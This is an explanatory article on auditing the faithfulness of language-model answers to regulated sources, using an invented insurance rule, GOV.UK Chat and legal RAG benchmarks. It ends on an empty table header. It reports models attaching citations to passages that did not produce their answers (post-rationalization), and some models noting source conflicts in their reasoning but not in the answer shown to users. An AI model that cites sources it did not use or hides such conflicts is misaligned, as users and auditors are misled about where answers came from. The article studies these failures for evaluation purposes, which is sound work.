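# Checking whether a language model's answers faithfully reproduce source documents in regulated work

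## What is being checked, and why regulated text is hard to restate

Organisations in regulated fields increasingly use large language models, which are programs that generate text, to answer questions from documents that bind them or their customers, such as a financial rulebook, an insurance policy, a patient's clinical notes or a ministry's published guidance. In May 2026 the Government Digital Service (2026), the British unit behind the GOV.UK website, launched GOV.UK Chat, an app feature that answers the public's questions from some 80,000 pages of official guidance. Checking such an answer means comparing it with its source document, the authoritative text it should report. The answer is faithful if it states only what the source supports and leaves out nothing that changes its meaning for the question asked.

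Some wrong answers are easy to catch. The troublesome ones look almost exactly like right ones. Take the following rule, which is invented and which no regulator has issued:

> 7.1 An insurer must decide a claim within 30 days of receiving proof of loss.
>
> 7.2 Where it has notified the policyholder in writing that it suspects fraud, it must decide within 90 days.
>
> 7.3 It may ask for further documents once.

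Proof of loss here means the papers that establish the loss and its amount. Real rules are similar. California's rule, as quoted on the law blog Property Insurance Coverage Law, gives an insurer at most forty calendar days after receiving proof of claim to accept or deny the claim.

Suppose a policyholder asks a chatbot how long the insurer has to decide, and gets this reply: "The insurer should decide within 30 days of your filing the claim."

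The chatbot's reply is fluent and gives the right number of days, but it makes three errors. It changes "must" to "should", which turns a duty into advice. It counts from the filing of the claim instead of the receipt of proof of loss. It also omits the exception for suspected fraud. Leaving out Rule 7.3 does no harm, because nothing in it alters the period. If the policyholder files on 1 March and the insurer receives proof of loss on 20 March, the rule gives the insurer until 19 April, but the chatbot's version gives it only until 31 March. If the insurer has given written notice that it suspects fraud, it has until 18 June. Rule 7.2 names no starting event, so a reader has to take it from 7.1 to work out that date.

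### How the answer comes about

A language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in enormous amounts of text. During training, software adjusts the model's billions of numerical parameters to improve these predictions. Further training then shapes the model to follow instructions. To produce an answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token given all the text so far. Software picks one, appends it and repeats the process until the answer is complete. No step in this process looks up a rule. "The insurer should decide within 30 days" is an ordinary English phrase, so the model can produce it as a likely continuation whether or not the rule imposes a duty.

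A closed-book model answers from its parameters alone, with no passages supplied. In *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026) ran two small models this way on questions from the rulebooks of Abu Dhabi's international financial centre. The models produced plausible regulatory prose that misstated obligations, dropped binding conditions and cited nothing. A larger model would presumably have retained more of the rulebooks, but its answers would still come without a provision to check them against, and its training might predate the latest amendment.

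Retrieval-augmented generation puts source text into the model's input. GOV.UK Chat works this way, and the Government Digital Service's October 2025 transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, describes the steps.

The team starts with more than 700,000 pages and keeps about 100,000 after removing those likely to hold personal data or otherwise unsuitable for a chatbot. Software then splits these pages at their headings into roughly 700,000 short pieces, or chunks.

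To make the chunks searchable, an embedding model converts each one into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The same model converts each question, and the search engine returns the chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals 1 when they point the same way. Many systems add an older method, BM25, which scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. Deußer and colleagues took 80% of each passage's score from the vectors and 20% from BM25, because vectors alone give too little weight to exact identifiers such as rule numbers and defined terms. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), GOV.UK Chat also ranks the results by document type, which puts current guidance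 above text that is merely similar.

Finally, the software gives the model the best chunks, the question and an instruction to answer only from those chunks, and the model generates an answer. In the October 2025 version, the model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Another language-model pass screens the draft before the user sees it with links to the source pages. The instructions also tell the model to ignore its training data, but they cannot remove the effects of training. Supplying the chunks makes faithful wording more likely but does not guarantee it.

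### The wrong passage, or the right one misreported

An answer built like this can fail because the search missed the governing text (a retrieval failure) or because the model misreported text it was given (a generation failure). Better document splitting and search fix retrieval failures, but they do little to stop a model from writing "should" where the retrieved text has "must".

When retrieval fails, it tends to return passages on the right topic but with the wrong law. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) tested several search systems on Canadian case law. One question came from a person whose former partner kept entering their home even after the police had stepped in. Two of the systems returned a useless passage about police officers entering a suspect's trailer during a murder investigation, which matched the question only in involving a home, unwanted entry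 and police. *Legal-DC* (2026), a test on legal documents, describes searches that matched a word such as "responsibility" or "purchase" but missed the clause that answered the question. The model may then write a fluent answer from the irrelevant text. The best search that Deußer and colleagues built for the Abu Dhabi rulebooks left the right passage out of its top ten results nearly a quarter of the time.

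To measure how much search contributes to errors, Zhao and colleagues ran three fairly light models twice, once with chunks only from the documents behind the legal annotators' own answers and once with whatever the system's search found. They scored each answer by the share of its claims that the annotators' answer supported. Scores were 58–63% with the right documents and 42–49% with the system's own search, so search lowered each model's score by about 15 points. Even with the right documents, the scores overstate the models' errors, because a true detail that the annotator left out counts against the answer. But some of the errors are real. The researchers examined 25 claims that the supplied documents did not support, all from the best model in the run with the right documents, and judged 58% of them to be hallucinations. The errors included confusing "shall not" with "may not".

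A passage can also be lost after the search finds it. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes "packing" failures, where the text finally given to the model lacks the evidence that answers the question. A search log can therefore contain the right passage even though the model wrote its answer without it.

Published rules for sorting errors by cause differ. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) starts with retrieval. If the retrieved chunks lacked what the answer needed, the error is a retrieval failure, whether or not the answer matches those chunks. If the chunks were adequate and the answer departs from them, it is a generation failure. If the retrieval and generation scores both look fine but the answer still counts as wrong, a person examines the reference answer and the scoring. This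 rule identified the planted cause in 91% of 600 simulated wrong answers, though simulated errors are probably easier to classify than real ones.

*Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) applies the tests in the opposite order. It first classes any answer that the retrieved passages do not support as a hallucination. It then classes a supported but incorrect answer as a retrieval error if the search missed the relevant passage, or a reasoning error if the search found it. An answer that a model invented after a failed search is therefore a hallucination in this scheme but a retrieval failure in the other. A buyer needs to know which order a supplier used to interpret its "hallucination rate".

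Butler and Butler also conclude that search matters most. On 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, 94% of answers were correct with the best embedding model, against 74% and 76.5% with its two rivals. Choosing between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the figure by less than two points. However, their company, Isaacus, makes the winning embedding model, and Zhao and colleagues found the same model slightly behind its general-purpose competitors on Canadian cases, so the size of the gap is less credible than the general conclusion about search.

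A single sentence can contain both retrieval and generation failures. If the splitter had put 7.1 and 7.2 in separate chunks and the search had returned only 7.1, the missing fraud exception would be a retrieval failure. The "should" and the filing date would be generation failures, because the model's input included 7.1, which states both points correctly.

### Where a rule keeps its meaning

A paraphrase that keeps the gist is good enough for most prose, but much of the meaning of regulated text depends on small words, and sometimes on things that are not words.

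The verbs that express obligation are the clearest example of text that is hard to restate. The British government's *Functional Standards writing style guide* (2024) reserves "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations that a body must follow or explain, and "may" for permissions. It warns against using "may not" to mean "shall not", presumably because "may not" can also mean "might not". GOV.UK's writing guidance, *Use clear language*, uses "must" for legal requirements, "need" for administrative ones and "can" for options. Two guides from the same government therefore use different words for requirements, and a model that treats all these verbs as rough synonyms will eventually change someone's obligations.

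The wording of a provision does not always show whether it is binding. In the rulebook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, a letter marks the status of each provision. The FCA's *Reader's Guide* (2024) explains that most provisions marked R create binding obligations, while those marked G are guidance that a firm need not follow. Software that copies the sentence without the letter loses this distinction. Converting the rulebook to plain text also removes italics, which mark expressions defined in the glossary, according to the FCA's *Guidance on the Glossary of definitions*. If "proof of loss" were such a term in rule 7.1, "filing the claim" would not be a synonym for it.

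Exceptions and conditions often appear in a neighbouring paragraph or in the opening words of an article several lines up. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) gives an example from Article 150 of Brazil's constitution. One item names religious entities, temples and their charitable organisations, but states no legal consequence for them. The governing clause above it contains the prohibition, including whom it binds and what it forbids. To reduce this problem, GOV.UK Chat passes each chunk to the model with the headings above it. This supplies context from higher up the page, but a heading over 7.1 would not bring in the exception in 7.2. Rulebooks are also repetitive, and Deußer and colleagues note that provisions in different chapters often use nearly identical wording but differ in scope or exemptions.

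A restatement can keep a number and still be wrong, because a limit can be a minimum or a maximum and a deadline runs from a specific event. Since 1 January 2026, California law has barred insurers from demanding proof of loss sooner than 100 days after a loss connected with a state of emergency. The California Department of Insurance (2026) specifies that the period runs from the date of the loss, not from the declaration of the emergency. Restating this as "You have 100 days from the declaration" would give the wrong starting date, and "The insurer must allow you at most 100 days" would turn a minimum into a maximum. In the invented rule, the word "once" in 7.3 also sets a limit, and without it the insurer could keep asking for documents indefinitely.

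Cross-references spread an answer over several passages. *RIRAG* (Gokhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to generate 27,869 questions from the Abu Dhabi rulebooks, and about a quarter of the questions draw on two to six passages. Even if a search finds most of the passages such a question needs, the answer can still omit a duty.

Regulated text also changes over time. De Martim points out that an amending law typically states only the new wording, so finding out what a provision required on a past date means applying a chain of amendments in order. A provision may also enter into force on one date and begin to apply on another. The Financial Conduct Authority's rulebook contains transitional provisions with their own start and expiry dates, and where the website and the legal instrument differ, the instrument prevails. The auditor therefore has to decide which text, as of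 which date, counts as the source document before checking an answer against it. De Martim argues that retrieval has changed the typical failure in legal work from invented citations to real documents that are out of date or stripped of their context. He bases this on legal theory and existing studies and reports no measurements of his own. A check for invented citations would miss documents that are real but outdated or missing context.

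### What an audit has to deliver

An audit before use starts by defining an error, because the definition greatly affects the result. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems on the European Union's data protection regulation and counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or did not support it. The system with the lowest claim-level rate paired BM25 with GPT-5. Across its 149 answers, 1.5% of claims were hallucinated, but 20.1% of answers contained at least one such claim. These figures are consistent because the answers averaged about 18 claims each, and independent errors at 1.5% per claim would affect roughly 24% of answers of that length. Counting only contradicted claims lowers the share of affected answers to 10.7%.

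GOV.UK Chat's headline accuracy is 90%, up from 76% at the earliest benchmark. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), assessors pass an answer only if it meets every standard of published content, and failed answers have often covered just part of the question. A looser definition of accuracy would have given the same answers a higher score.

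The auditor needs a method that would catch both the "should" in the insurer example and a wholly invented rule. The audit then has to report the error rate with its uncertainty, because a different set of 149 questions would have given a somewhat different percentage. It also has to end with a decision on whether that rate is low enough for the intended use, given the firm's legal duties and what a policyholder could lose by acting on the wrong date.

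## Faithful, correct, applicable: properties that come apart

A model's answer about a rulebook can be right or wrong in four respects. It is supported if a careful reader of the source would have to accept it. A legal answer is true if it matches the rule in force. It is applicable if the rule it rests on governs the user's situation. It is derived from the source if the model worked it out from the text instead of recalling it from training. Most answers that have one of these properties have the others too, so it is easy to test for one and assume the rest.

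The invented insurance rule can pull them apart. Suppose that paragraph 7.1 used to allow 45 days, that the regulator has since cut this to 30, and that the firm's search index still holds the old version. Paragraph 7.2, the exception for suspected fraud, is the same in both versions. A policyholder who has received a written notice of suspected fraud asks how long the insurer has to decide. The right answer is 90 days. Each of these wrong answers has exactly one of the four properties:

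| Answer | Where it came from | Supported | True | Applicable | Derived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "An insurer has 45 days from receiving proof of loss." | The model's memory of the old rule | Yes | No | No | No |
| "An insurer has 30 days from receiving proof of loss." | The model's memory of the new rule | No | Yes | No | No |
| "Your insurer suspects fraud, so it has 60 days." | The right rule, with a misremembered number | No | No | Yes | No |
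| "An insurer has 45 days from the day you file." | The retrieved passage, with the starting event misread | No | No | No | Yes |

The second answer counts as true because it states the ordinary rule correctly. The old document supports the first answer, but the answer is not faithful to it because it omits 7.2, which the question made relevant. If the search had missed 7.2, the same answer would have been faithful to the model's input but still wrong for this policyholder.

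### What counts as support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a precise definition of support, called "attributable to identified sources". A statement meets this standard if the system supplies a passage with it and an ordinary reader would agree that, "according to" that passage, the statement is true. The evaluator chooses how confident the reader has to be.

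A statement must make sense by itself before it can be checked against a source. In one example, a chatbot discussing George Harrison's first solo album adds, "he was 25 years old". The full statement is that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The supporting passage doesn't state his age, but it gives his birth date in February 1943 and the album's release date in November 1968. The statement still counts as supported because the age can be calculated from those dates.

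Support therefore covers short inferences as well as restatements, and careful checkers can disagree about the inferences. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a total running time of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. This follows from the three films' separate running times only if the reader knows which films make up the trilogy and assumes that all three figures refer to the theatrical editions. In the insurance case, the current 7.1 supports "the insurer has until 19 April" if the question gave 20 March as the date of receipt. The definition also attaches a time to every statement, because the meaning of a claim such as "the limit changed last year" depends on when it is made.

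Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude truth from their test. They take the source as given and leave its quality to other measures, so an answer that faithfully reproduces an outdated rulebook gets full marks.

An older vocabulary sorts unsupported statements by where their material comes from. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a study of one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) called a hallucination intrinsic if it misused material from the article and extrinsic if it added material the article did not contain. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for mayor of London and named Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival. A model's summary called Khan a "former London mayor", which is intrinsic because it combines a name and an office from the article in a way the article does not support.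 Another summary dated the election to 2016, which is extrinsic because the article gave no year.

For the insurance rule, "an insurer must decide an ordinary claim within 90 days" would be intrinsic, because it uses a number from the wrong paragraph of the rule. "An insurer must pay interest if it is late" would be extrinsic, because nothing in the rule covers interest.

A statement can have either label and still be true, as the year 2016 was. *FaithBench* (2024), a test of summaries by language models, gives a simpler example. If a passage states that water has a smell, the answer "water is odorless" is true but is still a hallucination with respect to that passage.

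### A real rule that does not apply

Support and truth both concern the statement. Applicability also depends on who is asking, where and when. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should judge legal answers by whether each claim has legal warrant. They limit this to consequential claims, the ones that could change what a user does, such as a deadline or a right. A claim has warrant if the authority behind it meets five conditions:

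1. It exists.
2. It applies in the user's legal context, which includes the jurisdiction, the court and the stage of the case.
3. It is current for the date in question.
4. It has the legal status that the answer gives it.
5. It supports the claim.

An answer fails the fourth condition when it presents a dissenting opinion or an agency's FAQ page as binding law. It would also fail if it quoted a guidance provision from the Financial Conduct Authority's rulebook as if it were a rule.

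Their main example is a user who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the time limit for an appeal is 30 days. The chatbot answers "Yes" and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule exists, concerns deadlines for civil appeals, and does give 30 days. But the next provision, Rule 4(a)(1)(B), gives 60 days when the federal government or one of its agencies is a party, as in this case. In the pilot version of the question, the court entered judgment on 1 May 2026. A user who read the chatbot's answer in mid-June would conclude that the time to appeal had run out, when about two weeks were left.

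A citation check can easily miss this error because the cited rule supports the sentence "Rule 4(a)(1)(A) gives 30 days" but not "you have 30 days", which is the claim the user will act on. The same answer and citation would have been correct if the opponent had been a private company.

Taranukhin and Shwartz record such cases by replacing the yes-or-no verdict on support with seven labels. Support can be direct, inferential or partial, and the 30-day answer has partial support. The source can also contradict the claim, be on the right topic but not address the point, or be out of scope because of its date, jurisdiction or status. The last label, "unsettled", covers questions on which valid authorities conflict or none controls. They also use this label to answer the objection that law is too contested for reproducible labels.

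They separately score the system's type of response: answering, narrowing the question, asking for a missing fact, warning, abstaining or correcting a false premise. A system that refuses every question makes no false claims, but it fails this second score whenever a useful answer was available.

They also weight claims by potential harm. With $w(c)$ as the weight of claim $c$, the weighted error is

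$$\frac{\sum_{c} w(c)\cdot[c \text{ is unsupported, overbroad or out of scope}]}{\sum_{c} w(c)}$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Suppose an answer makes four background claims of weight 1 and states one deadline, of weight 6, and only the deadline is wrong. One claim in five is wrong, but the weighted error is 6/10, or 60%. The weights in this example are arbitrary, and in a real evaluation they would strongly affect the result. For this reason Taranukhin and Shwartz want evaluators to fix the weights in advance and report how much the score changes under different ones.

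The pilot is small, with six questions and three hand-written answers to each. The correct answer to each question depends on a condition, such as the type of opponent, an overruled precedent or a missing jurisdiction. For each question, one answer states the default rule, one refuses with a general disclaimer, and one gives only as much as the authority allows. The 18 outputs contain 42 pairs, each a claim and the authority it relied on. All 18 outputs passed for existence and topical relevance. Five of the six default answers failed on warrant. The sixth passed because it concerned an appeal against a private company, where 30 days is correct. All six refusals failed on the choice of response.

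The pilot tests the labels, not any deployed system. Taranukhin and Shwartz designed the default answers to look well sourced and still go wrong, so five out of six is not an error rate. The perfect score for existence means less than it seems to because some outputs cite nothing, including one that only refuses to give advice on housing law. The pilot does show that an answer can pass the usual citation checks and fail on warrant. How often this happens in practice is still unknown, and the researchers accept that their case would weaken if warrant labels rarely changed the verdict of simpler checks.

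Labeling also takes a lot of expert time. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate 10 to 20 minutes per question for a first pass in a narrow field, plus 20 to 40 minutes of legal review for difficult questions. A set of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 expert hours if every question needed legal review.

*NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai law, provides evidence on the third condition, currency. It measures how often models' answers agree with court decisions when the models receive either the statute in force for the case or today's text, which is the wrong source for an old case. Where the cited sections had since been repealed, answers agreed with the court 58.4% of the time with the statute in force for the case and 53.9% with today's text. Where the law had not changed, the two figures were almost equal.

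The researchers also sorted 759 questions with amended sections by hand. For 428 of them, the amendment had changed the rule needed to answer the question, and using today's text lowered the average score by 0.45 points. Answers that agreed with the court averaged about 5. For the other 331, the amendment had changed only the phrasing, and the average loss was zero. An automatic comparison of two versions would flag both groups, so someone still has to read the changes.

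### Read from the source or recalled from memory

As long as the model's memory and the document agree, the user gets the same answer from either. But when the rule changes and the firm updates its documents, a model that has been answering from memory will keep giving the old number, even though it passed every earlier test.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also causally influenced the statement. Their use of "faithful" concerns how the answer was produced, whereas the ordinary sense is that the answer's content matches the source. A model can produce an answer from memory and then cite a document that happens to support it, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. For example, a model that has learned in training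 that Berlin is the capital of Germany can cite a document containing that fact without having used it, and the citation will look exactly like a faithful one. The model might even cite a document about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there.

To look for post-rationalization, the researchers tested Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to produce cited answers. They first collected its answers to real search questions, with citations to Wikipedia passages. They then took short cited phrases from those answers, typically two to four tokens long, added each phrase to the end of a different document and ran the question again. The model cited the altered document for the phrase in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when the model had rated it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

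These figures show that Command R+ often attached citations by matching words. They are weaker evidence that it answered from memory, because a model could read the fact in one document and cite another that contained the same phrase. The paper's summary reports that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, but that is the rate for planted phrases in one kind of document, not for the model's ordinary citations. The experiment also tested only one model, which is now old.

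Rewarding models for correct answers does not seem to reduce post-rationalization, in which a model cites a passage that did not produce its sentence. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three search agents with the models they were trained from. The training used reinforcement learning to reward answers that software could verify. Across four datasets, eleven of the twelve comparisons showed no reliable change in post-rationalization, and the twelfth showed a rise of 3 percentage points. The training objectives did not score whether the cited passage had produced the sentence.

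### Changing the source to see whether the answer follows

The altered-source test addresses the question more directly: change a fact in the document and see whether the answer changes with it. *Cited but Unused* (2026) sets out a version that needs no human judgement:

1. Find a value that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, but not in the question.
2. Replace it with a false value everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
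3. Generate the answer again.
4. If the answer contains the new value, the model used the passages. If it contains the old one, the model relied on memory. If it contains both or neither, discard the case.

For the current insurance rule, the tester could change "30 days" in 7.1 to "47 days". Changing it to 90 would be a mistake because 90 already appears in 7.2, so an answer of "90 days" could come from either paragraph. The tester also needs to change the figure in every passage that states it. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between the supplied text and the model's memory from conflicts between passages and inconsistencies within the model's memory. If a heading or a second document still has "30 days", the passages conflict, and an answer of 30 no longer shows that the model relied on memory.

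*FIDES* (2026) notes that a failure cannot come from the search, because the tester supplies the passage and makes a single controlled edit. The test therefore isolates failures in generation.

An edit can also change more than a number. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a Chinese test on environmental law enforcement, changes the conditions for a penalty or the range of a fine. The model should then reach a different conclusion, but it should not impose a heavier penalty if the facts of the case do not meet a newly added condition. This test is closer to regulated work than swapping a value, because an answer can copy a new number correctly and still apply the rule to the wrong people. The benchmark presents the altered law in the same conversation as the original. An auditor who wants to tell whether an answer comes from the source or the model's memory should start a new conversation, so that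 the old rule is not in the model's input.

The method goes back to Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took questions that a model already answered correctly and replaced the answer in the accompanying passage. In one passage the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany, and the model still answered "Germany". They summarised the results as a memorization ratio,

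$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers that keep the original value and $p_s$ the share that adopt the substitute. If 20 answers in 100 keep the old value, 50 adopt the new one and 30 give something else, the ratio is 20/70, or 29%. The 30 other answers drop out of the formula although most of them are probably wrong, so an audit should report all three counts.

When a passage was altered to give a different answer, models from 2021 still gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases with some training data and up to 75% with other data. Larger models did this more often, with the share on familiar questions rising from under 15% to at least 50% as model size grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. The models were particularly likely to keep numbers and dates. When researchers replaced one with a word of the wrong type, the model kept the original at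 least 83% of the time on familiar questions, though this is arguably sensible when the altered passage makes no sense. Simply adding altered passages to the training data cut the share on one set of questions from 29.5% to 2.6%.

Recent models follow the document far more readily, at least when instructed to. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight models, including versions of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 200 simple questions, such as who directed a certain film, each with a document that named the wrong person or thing. When the prompt told the models to answer only from the document, between 95% and 99% of answers followed it, and none reverted to the correct answer. A rule with exceptions is harder to reproduce faithfully than a director's name, so a firm cannot assume the same figures for its own documents.

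The study also shows why reading a model's written reasoning can't replace the altered-source test. In 71 cases, a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two prompts. The written reasoning in these pairs was almost as similar as in pairs with matching answers (0.784 versus 0.817, on a scale where unrelated texts scored 0.14). In one case, the model listed the same three facts about a Japanese astronomer both times, but accepted the claim that he was a politician in one answer and rejected it in the other.

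Close adherence to the document creates a different risk, because the document may be wrong. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models. They chose 86 questions in health, psychology and economics that every model could reliably answer unaided, and generated documents arguing for a wrong answer. No system prompt told the models which source to prefer. In a multiple-choice version, most answers adopted the document's error, and only about a third of responses mentioned any conflict. Gemini and the open-weight models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the answer shown to the user.

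Luo and colleagues then embedded the documents in realistic requests, such as updating a hospital's protocol for chest wounds from a text that recommended the wrong procedure. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible errors but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. The models themselves, rather than medical or economic experts, rated the errors' plausibility, so it is uncertain exactly how much detection falls as plausibility rises. Still, a superseded deadline of 45 days is about as plausible as an error can be, so a firm can't count on the model to notice it.

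For most regulated uses, a firm should want the model's answer to follow the document, because otherwise the model will override the rulebook whenever its training disagrees. But the firm then has to keep the documents correct by other means. Testing each question with only one altered value is also weak evidence that the model follows the document. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) criticises benchmarks on conflicts between documents and training for scoring one answer per question instead of holding the question fixed and varying only the context. An auditor can run each question with the original passage, with several altered ones, and with no passage, to see what the model recalls unaided.

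### True statements that the source does not contain

Researchers disagree about how to treat a statement that is true but absent from the source. Suppose the chatbot gives the insurer's deadline correctly and adds, "If it is late, it must pay interest." The insurance rule doesn't mention interest, but another statute requires it. Some evaluators would count this as an error and others as a helpful addition.

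Maynez and colleagues argued that an addition is acceptable if it is factual and improves the summary, because people naturally draw on background knowledge when they write summaries. The BBC journalists' own one-sentence summaries contained unsupported material in 76.9% of cases, more than the best model's. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) agrees that correct additions could improve a summary. *Know Your Audience* (2024), a study of plain-language summaries of research papers, argues that new but correct information poses less risk than a reversed finding and takes less expertise to fix. A count that treats the two alike hides these differences in risk and required expertise.

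The first argument for strictness is that truth is hard to establish. *HALoGEN* (2025), a benchmark that covers both summaries and open questions, fixes one "source of truth" for each scenario because many facts have no single agreed definition of established knowledge. In regulated work, the firm has usually already chosen the rulebook as its source. A checker who has only the rulebook cannot confirm the claim about interest, and neither can a user who follows the link beneath the answer. If the interest statute changes, nobody responsible for the insurance documents will know that the chatbot's answers depended on it.

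Maynez and colleagues checked the information that models had added beyond the source and found that over 90% of these extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Those models were far weaker than today's, so the share of true additions is probably higher now. The choice of whether to count true additions as errors therefore matters more, because a lenient rule would excuse more statements.

The same study shows how excusing factual hallucinations affects the measured rate. The best model, BERTS2S, produced hallucinated summaries 73.1% of the time on the strict count, but 65.3% when summaries that annotators judged factual were excused. For PTGEN, an older model without large-scale pretraining, the rate fell only from 75.3% to 72.7%, so the gap between the two models grew from 2.2 to 7.4 percentage points. On extrinsic hallucinations alone, the models' order reversed, because PTGEN had slightly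 fewer in total but more of BERTS2S's were true. Excusing true hallucinations favours models that have memorised more, and memorisation is of doubtful value in a system that is supposed to report a document.

A lenient count also takes more work. Maynez and colleagues needed a second round of assessment, in which three annotators checked each of 1,869 summaries using Wikipedia and Google Search. The legal equivalent would be searching for any authority that might make the statement true.

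In regulated work, the case for the strict rule is stronger when an answer presents a claim as coming from the source, because the user will believe that it does. The objection about harm is still sound, but an auditor can address it by recording true additions in a separate column. If 10 of 200 answers misstate the source and another 14 only add true information, the error rate is 12% on the strict count and 5% on the lenient one. A supplier who reports only the 5% should have to explain who checked that the 14 additions were true and what they checked them against.

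## Fabrication, contradiction, distortion and omission

An answer can misreport its source in four ways. A fabrication is a claim about something the source does not address. A contradiction is a claim that the source shows to be false. A distortion resembles a statement in the source but changes its force, scope, condition, number or date. An omission leaves out a condition, exception or duty relevant to the question.

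Reviewers find these errors in different ways. If they search the source for a fabricated claim, they find nothing. For a distorted claim, they find a passage that seems to support it, so they have to compare the two word by word. They can find an omission only by starting from the source, because the answer contains nothing to look up.

### Where one kind ends and the next begins

The examples again use the invented insurance rule, which allows 30 days from proof of loss to decide a claim (7.1), 90 days after a written notice of suspected fraud (7.2), and one request for further documents (7.3).

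An unsupported claim is a fabrication if it and the source could both be true, and a contradiction if they couldn't. If a rule sets a deadline for insurers but never mentions interest, "a late insurer must pay interest" is a fabrication, and "an insurer can take as long as it needs" is a contradiction. "A late insurer owes no interest" is also a fabrication, even though it may look like a safe reading, because the rule leaves the point open.

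Some models treat missing information as a "no". For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 18,000 responses that six models wrote from supplied text or data, and had annotators mark the unsupported words. One task was to describe a business from a list of its attributes, some of them blank. Some models often took a blank to mean that the business lacked the feature, and the researchers counted this as an error. It accounts for 209 of the 354 errors marked in GPT-4's descriptions, so the decision to count it more than doubled the model's total.

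Contradiction and distortion overlap. The claim "An insurer must decide within 20 days" conflicts with the source, but it also restates provision 7.1 with one element changed. A workable convention is to call an error a distortion if reviewers can point to the provision it restates and name what changed. They would then use contradiction for claims that conflict with the source without restating any part of it, such as "the rule sets no time limit".

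If the wrong number had been 60 instead of 20, the answer would not have logically contradicted 7.1, because an insurer that must decide within 30 days must also decide within 60. But a policyholder would take 60 days as the limit and wait a month too long. Reviewers therefore have to judge a claim by how the person asking would understand it.

An answer can leave out the exception in 7.2, which is an omission, or contradict it, which is a distortion. "An insurer must decide a claim within 30 days" leaves it out, while "an insurer must decide every claim within 30 days" contradicts it. A reviewer can tell the two apart by adding the missing text to the end of the answer. The error was an omission if the result makes sense and a distortion if it contradicts itself.

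### Three published schemes

Niu and colleagues divide errors into conflicts with the source and "baseless information", and classify errors of each type as evident or subtle. An evident conflict is easy to verify, as when an article reported that most of about 500 injured people had reached Kathmandu by road and a model wrote that a team had airlifted them. A subtle conflict replaces a term with one that has different implications, as when a model changed "disparaging" to "disqualified" in a passage on trademark law. An example of evident baseless information is a model adding delivery when a restaurant's data listed takeout. A subtle example is a model changing a recipe's onions to "cooked onions".

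The line between evident and subtle errors is hard to apply consistently. In the published examples, an invented happy hour "from 4 pm to 7 pm" counts as subtle, but the invented delivery service counts as evident. The distinction is also a poor guide to harm. In the insurance rule, "20 days" would be an evident error and "should" a subtle one, yet "should" could cost a policyholder more.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, sort errors by how they arise. They work at the American bank BNY, and their ten categories cover summaries of financial texts:

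- entity swap, which attaches a fact to the wrong party
- numerical error
- negation flip, which inverts or drops a "not"
- temporal confusion
- causal fabrication
- unsupported inference
- detail fabrication
- merging claims, which fuses two statements into a false one
- omission of qualifiers, which makes a tentative claim definite
- over-generalisation

To build a test set, they had a model write fictional financial texts likely to cause each error, for example by placing 3.2% near 3.7% or burying a negation in a subordinate clause. An auditor can use the same features to choose which provisions of a real rulebook to test. In the insurance rule, 7.2 and 7.3 are easy to merge into "Where it suspects fraud, the insurer may ask for further documents once", which suggests that the insurer cannot ask in other cases.

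*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) classifies claims rather than errors, using six types: numerical, temporal, entity-attribute, comparative, regulatory and computational. The type determines how software checks a claim. For example, it has to recalculate a profit margin but only needs to look up a job title. Each claim then receives a verdict of supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

Of the 4,847 claims in the test set, 97.3% fitted exactly one type. Moving from three types to six raised the detector's F1, a score that reflects both missed errors and false alarms, from 87.1 to 91.4. Ten types gave 91.7, not a significant gain over six. For rulebooks, the six types leave a gap because none covers whether a rule requires something or only permits it. The regulatory type covers references to rules, such as an invented citation.

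| Kind of error | Niu and colleagues | Pawar and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
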